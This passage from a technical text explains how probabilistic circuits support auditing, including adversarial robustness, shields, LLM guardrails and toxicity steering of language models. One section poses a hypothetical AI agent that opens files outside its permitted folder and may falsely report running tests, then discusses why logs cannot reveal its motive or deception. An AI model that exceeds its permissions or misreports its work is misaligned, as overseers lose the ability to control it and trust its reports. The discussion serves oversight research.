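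The harmful flips were also chosen to damage the ordinary circuit. An attacker who targeted PETER's circuit might do more harm, so these results probably overstate PETER's robustness.

Robustness also makes the circuit a worse description of the current population. On clean records from the 16-variable NLTCS benchmark, the ordinary circuit had an average log-likelihood of −6.09, while PETER scored −6.79 allowing for one flip and −9.90 allowing for five. On harmfully corrupted records, PETER scored −11.75 with five flips, which is worse than the −11.09 from a uniform distribution over the 16 variables.

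The experiments measure only likelihood, so they don't show whether conditional probabilities such as approval rates become more reliable. An auditor who wants to know the current parity gap should query the ordinary circuit. The weight ranges above give a guaranteed answer for any shift that stays within them.

### Passing bounds through a circuit

Some inputs change because someone tampers with them. For example, a few stickers might make a neural network mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. *COLEP*, by Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), combines several neural networks with circuits that encode rules, such as "a stop sign is an octagon", and gives guarantees for the whole system.

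In their example, the main network gives the doctored image a 90% probability of being a stop sign, while a second network correctly gives it no chance of being an octagon. The circuit multiplies every combination that obeys the rule by e^w, where w is the strength of the rule. The corrected probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^w).

With w = 1.5, the value used in the experiments, this is 67%, so the rule weakens the mistake but doesn't reverse it. Reversing it would take a w above 2.2. The full system averages the corrected probabilities from several circuits, each with its own type of rule.

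To get a guarantee, the researchers use an existing technique, randomized smoothing, to bound each network's output over all small changes to the image. A formula then turns these bounds into bounds on the corrected probability. Suppose the stop-sign probability is between 0.8 and 0.95 and the octagon probability is between 0 and 0.1. The corrected probability increases with both, so it is between 0.47 (both at their lowest) and 0.85 (both at their highest).

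This bound is sound but may not be exact, because the two networks take the same image as input and there may be no single change to it that pushes both to their limits at once. The smoothing step relies on random samples (100,000 in these experiments), so its bounds have a small chance of being wrong, which Kang and colleagues account for separately.

The corrected probabilities go into conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The method scores how badly each label fits on a set of held-out examples, and uses these scores to choose a cutoff such that the set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. This works if new inputs are like the held-out ones, which tampering prevents. The certified bounds can restore the guarantee in two ways:

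- The auditor chooses the cutoff using the worst score that each held-out example could get under tampering. The sets may be larger, but they still contain the true label at least 90% of the time.
- The auditor keeps the ordinary sets and computes how far below 90% the coverage could fall.

Kang and colleagues tested COLEP on traffic signs, small photographs and animal pictures, using 28 to 187 rules per dataset. It guaranteed higher coverage than RSCP, an earlier method based on smoothing alone, for all three sizes of image change. Under an actual attack, ordinary conformal prediction fell below 90% coverage and COLEP stayed above it. The bound on coverage is proven, but COLEP's advantage over RSCP is an empirical result.

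The rules provably improve coverage with high probability if, among other conditions, the main network is right less than half of the time on attacked images and more than half of the time on clean ones.

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the rules being true. One of the sample rules is that speed-limit signs are square, although the German signs in the dataset are round. A wrong rule like this can make the sets larger or less useful, but the cutoff adjusts for it. The guarantee covers only images within a fixed distance of the original. It is also an average over all images, so coverage for a rare kind of sign could be well below 90%.

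## Turning a safety question into a query

The fairness and robustness checks each had their own algorithm. Most safety questions don't, so the auditor has to translate them into queries and check whether the circuit can answer them. Suppose the lender worries about bad loans, meaning loans to people who won't repay. The auditor uses the loan circuit and the variable Y from the fairness section, which is 1 if the applicant would repay.

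### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the variables that the circuit models. Here they are group S, income X, decision D and repayment Y. The circuit has no variable for the applicant's other debts, so no query can mention them.
2. Write the bad event as a condition on those variables. A bad loan is D=1 and Y=0.
3. Pick the query: a marginal, a conditional, an expectation or a maximum.
4. Split the query into elementary operations, such as multiplying two circuits or summing out a variable.
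5. Check that the circuit has the structure that each operation needs.

The third step needs care because one worry can lead to several queries with different answers. For the expected loss, assume the lender offers each applicant f = 10 + 20X − 4S thousand dollars, as before, and loses the whole amount on a bad loan.

| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many applicants end up with a bad loan? | marginal, P(D=1, Y=0) | 9.4% |
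| What share of loans goes bad? | conditional, P(Y=0 given D=1) | 15.2% |
| What share goes bad in group 1, and in group 0? | conditional, with S added to the evidence | 21.3% and 11.6% |
| How much does the lender lose per applicant? | expectation of f over bad loans | $1,743 |
| Which kind of applicant accounts for the most bad loans? | maximum over S and X | group 0 with a high income, 2.9% of all applicants |

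The last row shows the most common failure, not the riskiest applicants. High-income applicants from group 0 top the list because the lender approves so many of them, although only 10.7% of their loans go bad, compared with 29.2% for low-income borrowers from group 1. An auditor who asks for "the worst case" has to say whether that means the most common failure or the highest risk.

Translating a safety question into a query can also change the question without anyone noticing. The lecture slides *advanced probabilistic modeling & reasoning* (Vergari, 2024) translate "Can we certify no adversarial examples exist?" into the model's average output under random Gaussian noise. If 0.1% of noise samples make a classifier fail, the average still looks excellent, although harmful inputs exist. Randomized smoothing, described in the previous section, needs an additional theorem to turn such an average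 into a guarantee.

Safety questions fall into three groups according to how far the procedure gets:

| Group | Examples | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fits directly | probability of a listed harm in a given state, expected loss, a subgroup's risk | a smooth and decomposable circuit, and a compatible predictor if there is a separate one |
| Needs more | the worst case, the distance between two models, the effect of an intervention | determinism or compatibility, and for interventions also causal assumptions |
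| Has no variable to query | intent, deception, harms that nobody listed | evidence from outside the circuit |

### Splitting a query into operations

Vergari and colleagues treat each operation as a step that takes circuits as input and returns a circuit the next step can use. To compute the expected loss, the auditor multiplies the population circuit by the predictor and by the indicators for D=1 and Y=0, then sums out every variable. Component A contributes 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 12.8 = 0.512, where 12.8 is A's average offer. Component B contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 22.8 = 1.231, and the total is 1.743.

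The table lists sufficient structure for each operation and combines results from Vergari and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues. In the table, |p| is the number of connections in circuit p.

| Operation | Sufficient structure | Steps, at most about | Without that structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum out variables | smooth, decomposable | \|p\| | wrong totals for some weights |
| Product, p · q | compatible | \|p\| × \|q\| | #P-hard |
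| Whole-number power, pⁿ | structured-decomposable | \|p\|ⁿ | #P-hard |
| Any other power, such as 1/p | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | \|p\| | #P-hard |
| Quotient, p / q | compatible, with q deterministic | \|p\| × \|q\| | #P-hard |
| Logarithm, log p | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | \|p\| | #P-hard |
| Exponential, eᵖ | p is a weighted sum of single variables | \|p\| | #P-hard |
| Maximum over all variables | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | \|p\| | NP-hard |
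| Maximum over some variables, with the rest summed out | as above, and deterministic in the maximised variables alone | \|p\| | NP-hard |

Powers and logarithms need determinism because they don't distribute over a sum. For example, 1 / (0.2 + 0.3) is 2, while 1/0.2 + 1/0.3 is about 8.3. Determinism ensures that at most one term is non-zero for any input, so the computer can apply the function to each child separately. The exponential fails at product nodes instead, so determinism, a property of sum nodes, doesn't help.

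Vergari and colleagues also prove that little can be added to the list. To be added, a continuous function would have to split over sums or products in the same way, and only linear functions, powers, logarithms and exponentials do. The sigmoid isn't one of them, which is why the expected probability from a logistic regression needed an approximation.

To check a whole query, the auditor works backwards from its last operation. Take the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log q(x), which measures how badly circuit q predicts records drawn from p:

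- The last operation sums over all records, so p · log q has to be smooth and decomposable.
- That product requires p and log q to be compatible.
- The logarithm requires q to be deterministic, and it leaves the way q splits its variables unchanged.

The auditor therefore needs q to be deterministic, but p can be any circuit compatible with q.

In practice, the intermediate circuits stay much smaller than the worst case suggests. Vergari and colleagues ran such sequences of operations on circuits learned from 20 benchmark datasets. Multiplying two deterministic circuits produced one only slightly larger than the bigger input. Most queries took less than a second. The slowest was a Kullback–Leibler divergence on a DNA dataset, which took 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than 3 million connections. A specialised program for the same divergence took 220 seconds on that dataset, though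 it was up to ten times faster on smaller circuits.

The structure has to hold at every step, and an operation can destroy it on the way. This circuit, in which X is always 1 and Y is a fair coin, is deterministic:

0.5[X=1][Y=1] + 0.5[X=1][Y=0]

Summing out Y leaves 0.5[X=1] + 0.5[X=1], and both terms are non-zero when X=1. The most probable value of X has probability 1, but the fast method, which replaces the sum with a maximum, returns 0.5. Wang and colleagues use a version of this example to show that the conditions in an earlier paper on two-stage queries were not sufficient. Their own condition is the X-determinism of the previous section, meaning determinism in the variables that remain after summing.

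These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If a circuit doesn't meet them, the auditor can learn a new circuit with the right structure, approximate the difficult operation, or sample.

### The distance between two models

An auditor may want to know how far an updated model has moved from the approved one. Computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence tractably requires both circuits to be deterministic, and the loan circuit is not. Computing the squared distance, Σ (p(x) − q(x))², requires only that the circuits be compatible, because it expands into sums of the products p², q² and −2pq.

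Suppose component A's weight in the loan circuit rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The squared distance is 0.0046. On its own this number means little to an auditor, but it limits the total variation distance t:

t ≤ ½ √(number of states × squared distance).

With 8 states the limit is 0.096, and the true t is 0.073. With 40 yes-or-no variables, the number of states multiplies the limit by about a million, which makes it useless unless the squared distance is extremely small. The squared distance can still show which of several updates moved furthest by that measure, but the Circuit-Wasserstein distance from the previous section gives better guarantees about individual events.

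### The effect of an intervention

"Would more people get a loan if their incomes rose?" is a question about the effect of raising incomes, which a conditional query does not isolate. In the loan circuit, the lender approves 74.4% of high-income applicants and 47.4% of low-income ones, but the two groups also differ in ways that raising someone's income would not change.

Researchers write the probability under an intervention as P(D=1 | do(X=1)), where "do" means that someone sets X rather than observes it. If group influences both income and the decision, and nothing else influences both, the backdoor formula gives

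P(D=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(D=1 | X=1, s).

It averages over the groups as they occur among all applicants, instead of as they occur among those with high incomes. For the loan circuit this is 0.5 × 84.7% + 0.5 × 59.7% = 72.2%. The result depends on the causal assumption:

| Assumption | Approval if all incomes were low | Approval if all were high | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else influences both income and the decision | 47.4% | 74.4% | 27.1 points |
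| Group influences both | 51.0% | 72.2% | 21.2 points |
| The unlabelled type, A or B, influences both, and income has no effect of its own | 62% | 62% | 0 |

All three rows use the same circuit with the same probabilities. No query on S, X and D can show which row is right, because each assumption is consistent with the same eight-row table. To decide between them, the auditor needs an experiment or knowledge of how the lender decides.

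Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithms for such formulas on probabilistic circuits. The circuit describes only the observed data, and the user supplies the causal assumptions. The backdoor formula needs marginals, a reciprocal and products. Their algorithm for it requires a circuit that is structured decomposable and deterministic jointly in X, the variable being set, and S, the variables adjusted for. The number of steps then grows with the square of the circuit's size. Wang and colleagues later showed that if the circuit is also deterministic in S alone, the number of steps grows linearly and structured decomposability is no longer needed.

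When the common cause is unrecorded, an auditor can sometimes use the frontdoor formula, which requires a recorded variable that carries the whole effect of the intervention. Wang and colleagues reduced the time needed to compute the formula from cubic to quadratic.

Requiring a circuit to be deterministic in several sets of variables can make it fit the data worse. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that if a sum node is deterministic in two sets of variables, neither of which contains the other, but not in their overlap, then the circuit must give probability zero to some inputs. The sets {S} and {S, X} avoid this problem because one contains the other. But an auditor who wants to maximise over S for one question and over X for another could end up with a circuit that gives some real applicants probability zero.

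### Shields and guardrails

Some systems compute the probability of a listed harm while they run, then act on the result. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a shield checks each action against safety rules before the agent takes it. A traditional shield classifies each action as safe or unsafe. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead computes the probability that an action is safe in a given state, P(safe | state, action).

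A neural network turns the sensor readings into probabilities for a few facts. A program in ProbLog, the rule language from the fairness section, then uses them to compute the probability that an action is safe. In their example, the network assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle being ahead of a car, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

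The shield then conditions the agent's choice of action on being safe:

new probability of an action = old probability × P(safe | state, action) / P(safe | state).

In the example, the agent would accelerate half the time. If we assume for simplicity that its other actions are always safe, the probability of safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64. The shield reduces the probability of accelerating to 0.14 / 0.64 = 22% and raises the probability of safety to 84%.

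Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes the agent less safe in any state, as measured by the safety program. The gain in safety equals the variance of the actions' safety probabilities divided by their mean, here 0.1296 / 0.64 = 0.20. If every action is equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing. The method therefore shifts the agent towards safer actions but does not limit the remaining risk.

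An operator can set a limit and block every action whose probability of harm, given the context, exceeds it. At a limit of 10%, the car may not accelerate, because accelerating has a 72% probability of harm. If the operator is unsure of the 0.9 in the crash rule and accepts any value from 0.7 to 1, the probability of harm lies between 56% and 80%, and the cautious choice is to compare the 80% with the limit. This protects only against rules within that range.

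Probabilistic shields also help with training. With a shield that rejects actions, the agent may learn a poor strategy because it updates as if it had freely chosen the actions that passed. Yang and colleagues' compiled program is differentiable, so they can train through the shield, and they add a penalty of −log P(safe) for dangerous strategies. They prove that training converges to an optimal strategy if the safety information is perfect in every state, and report safer behaviour and higher reward than with other shields.

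A one-step query misses dangers that take longer to develop. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe now but leave no room to stop when it turns red. Writing all future steps into the program would require a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) instead learn the safety of whole manoeuvres, or options, such as "drive to the next intersection". They define an option's safety as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, an option with 20 steps that are each 99% safe has a safety of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

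The learner refines its estimate of an option's safety after every step. Suppose a step is 90% safe and the current estimate for the rest of the option is 80%. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the learner moves its estimate for the whole option partway towards it. Ascari and colleagues prove that the exact equation has a single solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The proof doesn't cover the error of the neural network that approximates this solution, so the option's probability is a learned estimate, even though the one-step probabilities are exact for the program.

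The experiments used a simulated city with a military zone that was always off limits and pedestrians who appeared at school time. On the larger map, an estimator trained in advance led to almost no safety violations. An estimator trained alongside the agent led to 87% fewer violations than unshielded options, and 83% fewer than a method that adds an adjustable penalty for violations. These results are averages over 10 runs. The experiments assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they don't show how well the method works when a rule is missing.

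Guardrails for language models, which screen prompts and answers, can use rules in a similar way. *R²-Guard* (2024) places safety rules in a probabilistic graphical model. People must annotate detailed safety categories and specify how they are connected. The paper lists this as a limitation, but also credits the explicit knowledge with making the guardrail more effective and robust than ones that learn only from data.

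In any such system, the answer also depends on whether the detectors' outputs are independent. Suppose one detector gives a prompt a 40% chance of being about weapons, another gives it a 50% chance of asking for instructions, and a rule classifies the prompt as unsafe if both are true. If the two are independent, the prompt has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. ProbLog treats its basic facts as independent, so an auditor of a probabilistic logic shield should check whether one foggy camera image could cause several detector errors at once.

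### Verifying neural networks directly

Other researchers also ask how likely an ordinary neural network's output is to be safe when its input follows a known distribution. Computing this probability exactly is intractable in general, so their methods give bounds or statistical guarantees.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) determines whether the probability of a safe output reaches a threshold. It handles networks built from ReLU units, which return max(0, y) for an input y. The method replaces each unit whose input could be positive or negative with straight lines above and below it, and uses those lines to compute bounds on the probability. It then tightens the bounds by considering y ≥ 0 and y < 0 separately.

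Take a tiny network with the output 1 − max(0, x), where the output is safe if it is positive and x follows a standard normal distribution cut off at −3 and 3. The upper line for max(0, x) runs from 0 at x = −3 to 3 at x = 3. With this line the output is certainly safe only if x is below −1, which gives a lower bound of 16%. A lower line fixed at 0 gives an upper bound of 100%. Splitting the problem removes the approximation:

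- If x < 0, the unit returns 0 and the output is always safe. This case has probability 50%.
- If x ≥ 0, the unit returns x and the output is safe when x is below 1, which contributes 34%.

The total equals the true 84%. A real network has many such units, and each split can double the number of cases, so the method splits first where the bounds are loosest. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound, meaning it never wrongly certifies a network, and complete, meaning it certifies every ReLU network that meets the threshold. They report better results than earlier methods on networks with a medium or large number of inputs. For non-Gaussian inputs, the method may have to estimate some probabilities by sampling, which makes the guarantee statistical too.

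Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes and prove for as many as possible that every input in the box is safe or that every input is unsafe. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.93 and the unsafe ones 0.02, the true probability of a safe output lies between 0.93 and 0.98. FairSquare used boxes in the same way to bound group ratios. The 2026 method samples inputs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe ones, cuts near it, and keeps dividing the most probable undecided box until the interval is narrow enough. On benchmarks that include an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a rocket lander, it was up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound. The samples only guide the cuts, so the bounds remain valid even if an unlucky sample slows the method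 down.

Sampling is the simplest approach and works for any system that the auditor can run. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, provide software that calculates how many samples a guarantee needs. In one example they want a network's output to stay inside a circle with probability 99.9%, and they want 99.9% confidence in the verdict. One method estimates the whole distribution of distances from the circle to within 0.001, and needs

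ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.001²) = 3,800,452 samples.

The other only finds a circle large enough to contain every sample, and needs 12,510 samples. An auditor who fixes the circle in advance needs only 6,905, because if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failure in that many samples would be less than 0.1%.

The method that uses fewer samples produces a much larger circle. In the experiment, the original circle had a radius of 20,000, and the auditor also wanted to know how far it could shrink. The method with 12,510 samples reduced the radius to about 16,200, because a single extreme output determines it. The method with 3.8 million samples reduced it to about 770. This smaller circle contains 99.9% of the samples, but the error can be up to 0.001, so the guarantee for future outputs is 99.8%, which allows twice as many failures as the auditor specified.

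| Method | Inputs it can handle | Systems it can handle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit query | a circuit | circuits with the structure the query needs | exact number for the circuit |
| Wang and Tsiotras | Gaussian, or others with more work | ReLU networks | whether the probability reaches a threshold |
| Li and colleagues | Gaussian | feedforward networks | interval that contains the true probability |
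| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues | anything the auditor can sample | anything the auditor can run | guarantee with a chosen confidence |

When the audited system is a neural network, these methods avoid the approximation error from fitting a surrogate circuit to it. They all depend on the assumed input distribution, though, and Gaussian noise around one input poorly represents the inputs that real users send. Sampling inputs from a population circuit is more realistic and, with the sample sizes above, gives a statistical guarantee about the network on the modelled population.

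### Questions with no variable to query

Suppose a company logs 10,000 runs of an AI agent, recording the type of task, the tools the agent used, and whether it opened a file outside its permitted folder, which it did in 300 runs. A circuit fitted to the logs can give the probability that the agent opens such a file for each type of task, or after it uses a particular tool. These are ordinary conditional queries, and their error margins come from fitting the circuit to the logs.

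The company probably also wants to know why it happened. The agent may have misread its instructions or tried to get round them. The auditor can add a motive variable M to the circuit, but the logs have no column for it. Learning therefore sums out M, so a circuit in which all 300 cases are deliberate fits the logs exactly as well as one in which none are. A query about M still returns a number, but that number depends on the learner's starting point and assumptions. The types A and B in the loan circuit have the same weakness.

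People could read the 300 transcripts and label each case as deliberate or accidental. The circuit could then compute how often reviewers apply each label, and for which tasks. This is useful, but the variable is now the reviewers' judgement. If the agent's written explanations are misleading, the reviewers may be wrong in the same direction every time, and labelling more transcripts won't correct that bias.

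Deception poses a similar problem, because it depends on the difference between what a system states and what it internally represents as true, and the logs contain only the statements. The auditor can still measure some symptoms, such as how often the agent reports running a test when the log has no record of one. A high rate is worrying whatever the cause, but a low rate doesn't rule out deception in cases where no log can contradict the agent.

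Harms that nobody listed are harder still, because the auditor doesn't know what to add. In the car example, "safe" means that no crash occurs under the rules in the program, so a car that avoids every obstacle but drives into a river counts as safe. If the rest of the model is right, the probability of a listed harm is only a lower bound on the probability of any harm.

A circuit can help a little here because it assigns a probability to every complete record. The auditor can have people examine the least probable records for problems that the list doesn't cover. This finds harms in unusual records but misses those in ordinary-looking ones. If a harm was common in the training data, the circuit will have learned to assign relatively high probabilities to records that contain it.

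## Auditing a language model through a circuit fitted to it

The agent logs in the previous section record what a system has already done. An auditor may also want to know what a language model is likely to write next, for example the probability that its answer will contain a slur or a customer's account number. Nobody can compute that probability exactly from the model itself in a reasonable time, but an auditor can fit a circuit to text the model has written and query the circuit instead.

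### Too many continuations

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far (the prefix). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a single continuation gives the exact probability of that continuation.

The probability that a slur appears in the next 32 tokens is a sum over the continuations that contain it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ continuations of that length. A sum like this splits into small ones in a decomposable circuit but not in a language model, where the probability of each token depends on all the text before it.

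The auditor can still sample continuations, but if a slur appears in one continuation in 100,000, getting a hundred examples for a single prefix takes about ten million samples.

### The hidden Markov model as a circuit

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a much simpler model of text. At each position it is in one of h hidden states. Each state has a table of token probabilities, from which the model draws the next token, and a table of transition probabilities, from which it draws the next state. If C_t(z) covers the tokens from position t to the end, starting in state z, then

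C_t(z) = (Σ_x p(x | z) · [X_t = x]) × (Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · C_{t+1}(z′)).

The product is decomposable because its first factor depends only on token t and its second only on later tokens. The circuit is smooth because the children of each sum have the same scope. Every product separates one token from all the later ones, so the circuit is also structured-decomposable. The circuit is usually not deterministic, because several states can produce the same token.

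To fit an HMM, researchers draw millions of texts from the language model and adjust the two kinds of table to make those texts as likely as possible. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, drew 10 million texts from GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model, and fitted an HMM with 4,096 states by expectation-maximisation. Drawing the texts took about 18 hours and fitting the HMM took 2 hours on a single graphics card. The procedure needs only the model's output, so an auditor could use it without seeing the model's weights.

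Researchers developed these surrogates to steer language models. GeLaTo, published in 2023, makes a model include given keywords. At each step, it multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by the HMM's probability that the keywords will appear by the end of the text. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which extends this to any condition that a deterministic finite automaton can check.

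### Combining the HMM with an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a text token by token. Its current state and the next token determine exactly one next state. Two states, "clean" and "seen", are enough to detect a forbidden token. The forbidden token moves the automaton from clean to seen, where it stays. For the phrase "gets cold", Zhang and colleagues use three states, and the middle one records that the last word was "gets".

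The automaton, unrolled over a fixed number of tokens, is also a circuit. Each of its products separates one token from the later ones, as in the HMM, so the two circuits are compatible. The auditor can therefore multiply them and sum out all the tokens.

Let R_k(z, s) be the probability that the automaton ends in an accepting state after k more tokens, if HMM state z produces the next token and the automaton is now in state s. Summing over the next token x and the next hidden state z′ gives

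R_k(z, s) = Σ_x p(x | z) · Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · R_{k−1}(z′, next(s, x)).

R_0 is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Since all tokens that lead to the same automaton state have the same second factor, a program can add up their probabilities before multiplying by that factor.

For a forbidden token, R is 1 once the automaton has reached "seen". If f(z) is the probability of the forbidden token in hidden state z, the recurrence for the clean state becomes

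R_k(z) = f(z) + (1 − f(z)) · Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · R_{k−1}(z′).

Take an HMM with two hidden states, A and B (unrelated to the types in the loan circuit). State A is followed by A with probability 0.9, and B by B with probability 0.8. The forbidden token has probability 0.001 in A and 0.05 in B. Over two tokens, the chance that it appears is

- from A: 0.001 + 0.999 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.0069
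- from B: 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.001) = 0.088

If the two states are equally likely, the answer is the average, 0.048. More steps of the recurrence give longer horizons:

| Tokens ahead | From A | From B | A and B equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.0069 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.242 | 0.357 | 0.299 |

The risk from B is 13 times the risk from A over two tokens but only 1.5 times over twenty, because the HMM's starting state has less and less influence on later tokens.

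These figures are conditioned on the state that produces the next token. Zhang and colleagues condition on the state that produced the last token, which adds one transition at the start. Under their convention, the two-token risk is 0.9 × 0.0069 + 0.1 × 0.088 = 0.0150 after A and 0.0719 after B. An auditor who confuses the two conventions would misstate the risk after A by about a factor of two.

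To get the risk for a prefix, the auditor runs the HMM over it to find the probability of each hidden state, then averages the risks, weighted by those probabilities. The values of R don't depend on the prefix, so the auditor computes them only once. The number of steps grows with the length of the text, the number of connections in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states.

The automaton checks only the strings that the auditor lists. A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may split one word in several ways, and each inflection is a separate string. If the list omits any of these, the result is too low.

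### Scoring an attribute instead of a word

Toxicity isn't a single word, and a text can be more or less toxic. Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, computes the expected probability that the finished text will have an attribute such as "non-toxic". It needs a classifier that multiplies one weight per token:

P(non-toxic | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(x_n), with each weight between 0 and 1.

The expectation of this product splits in the same way as the automaton's probability:

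E_k(z) = (Σ_x p(x | z) · w(x)) × Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · E_{k−1}(z′), with E_0 = 1.

Forbidding a token is the special case where that token has weight 0 and all others have weight 1. If the token in the example is only mildly offensive and has weight 0.4, the average token weight is 0.9994 in state A and 0.97 in state B. Over two tokens, the expected probability of a non-toxic text is 99.6% starting from state A and 94.7% starting from state B.

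Weng and colleagues used these expectations to steer language models on three tasks. The first uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, and an automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rates them.

| Task | Model | Measure | Unsteered | With TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | GPT-2 large | chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 25.4% | 2.6% |
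| Avoid toxic text | Gemma-2B | same | 23% | 2% |
| Political and non-toxic text | GPT-2 large | same | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Political and non-toxic text | GPT-2 large | average political relevance, from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.344 |

In the third task, the model had to answer in the style of each of 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor. Fitting a classifier to about 300 question-and-answer pairs took about three seconds per character. For most characters, TRACE scored higher than a prompt describing the role. Steering made generation only about 10% slower.

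TRACE's output is not ready to use as an audit figure. TRACE scores a text by multiplying token weights, which ignores word order, so it can't tell an insult from a sentence that condemns the insult. On toxicity, the best classifier of this form had a cross-entropy of 0.386 against the scorer's ratings, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. The product also can't rise as the text gets longer, so with a weight of 0.999 on every token, a harmless text of 500 tokens would score 61%.

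Weng and colleagues also exaggerated the toxicity ratings before fitting the weights, to make the steering stricter. With their settings, a text that the scorer rates as 20% likely to be non-toxic is treated in training as 0.002% likely to be. An auditor would have to refit the weights to the original ratings.

The evaluations are not independent either. The role-playing classifier both steers and grades the text, and the scorers that grade toxicity and politics also supplied the training labels. However, on Gemma-2B, a separate language model gave the steered text 4.69 out of 5 and the unsteered text 4.39, where higher scores mean less toxic text.

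### Richer events

Two papers from 2026 extend the recurrence to events that a small deterministic automaton can't describe.

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) handles nondeterministic automata, in which one token can lead to several next states. Suppose the event is that at least one of 20 names occurs exactly once. A deterministic automaton has to track whether each name has occurred zero times, once or more than once, which takes about 3²⁰ states, or 3.5 billion. A nondeterministic automaton can track each name on a separate branch, so the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of names.

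Adding up the probabilities of all accepting paths can count the same text more than once. For the event "Alice and Bob occur two positions apart", the text "Alice Bob Bob Alice" qualifies in two ways and follows two accepting paths, so its probability would be counted twice. Computing the exact total is #P-hard in general. Sun and Meel estimate it by sampling accepted continuations and counting each one on only one designated path. Their estimate is within a chosen percentage of the exact probability under the HMM, with a chosen confidence.

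Sun and Meel tested the method on 500 constraints with a tolerance of 10%. For the 232 whose exact answer they could compute in time, the largest error was about 0.3%. The HMMs had only 128 states, which makes them crude models of language. Sun and Meel state that their guarantee doesn't cover the gap between the HMM and the language model.

*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) covers deterministic pushdown automata, which add a stack to the automaton's memory so that they can check nested structures such as brackets, JSON data or SQL queries. An auditor could ask how likely an agent's next command is to be well-formed. If the text so far has left "[(" open, the continuation must use some number of tokens, u, to close the round bracket and then close the square one in the tokens that remain. The algorithm adds up the probabilities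 over every value of u and every hidden state and automaton state possible when the round bracket closes.

The answer is exact for the HMM. In tests on randomly generated two-state HMMs and texts of up to 10 tokens, it matched the brute-force totals. These tests confirm the algorithm but don't involve a language model. The table the algorithm stores grows with the square of the number of hidden states, which will matter for HMMs with thousands of states. Scribner and colleagues also leave open what to do when the language model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of the grammar.

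| Method | Events | Answer for the HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | phrases, lengths and order, as a deterministic automaton | exact |
| Weng and colleagues | attributes scored by a product of token weights | exact |
| Sun and Meel | nondeterministic automata | within a chosen percentage, with a chosen confidence |
| Scribner and colleagues | nested structures, as a deterministic pushdown automaton | exact |

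### Good steering does not require an accurate surrogate

Zhang and colleagues report that text steered by Ctrl-G met its constraints every time. In their tests with human raters, they used it to steer a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 met the same constraints in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Ctrl-G blocks every token after which the HMM gives the constraint zero probability of being met. As long as those zeros are right, the text will meet the constraint, even if the HMM gives 0.3 where the true probability is 0.003. The results therefore don't show that the HMM's other probabilities are accurate.

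The toxicity scores don't show how accurate the surrogate is either. For Gemma-2B, Weng and colleagues fitted one HMM to 1 million texts and another to 10 million. The chance of a toxic continuation was 3% with the first and 2% with the second. To steer well, a surrogate only has to score dangerous tokens as worse than harmless ones, but an auditor needs the probability itself.

### How much context the HMM keeps

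Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that an HMM fitted to GPT-2 large barely responds to the prefix. When they replace "coach" with "employee" in "they fired the coach after just one", the HMM's distribution over the next token hardly changes, although "season" and "game" should be more likely after "coach".

The perplexity figures are broader evidence than this single example. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens of a text on average, so lower is better. An improved HMM, described below, has the same kind of hidden states as the ordinary one but gets more information from the prefix. On text from GPT-2 large, its perplexity was 10–15% lower than the ordinary HMM's overall and 60% lower for the next token.

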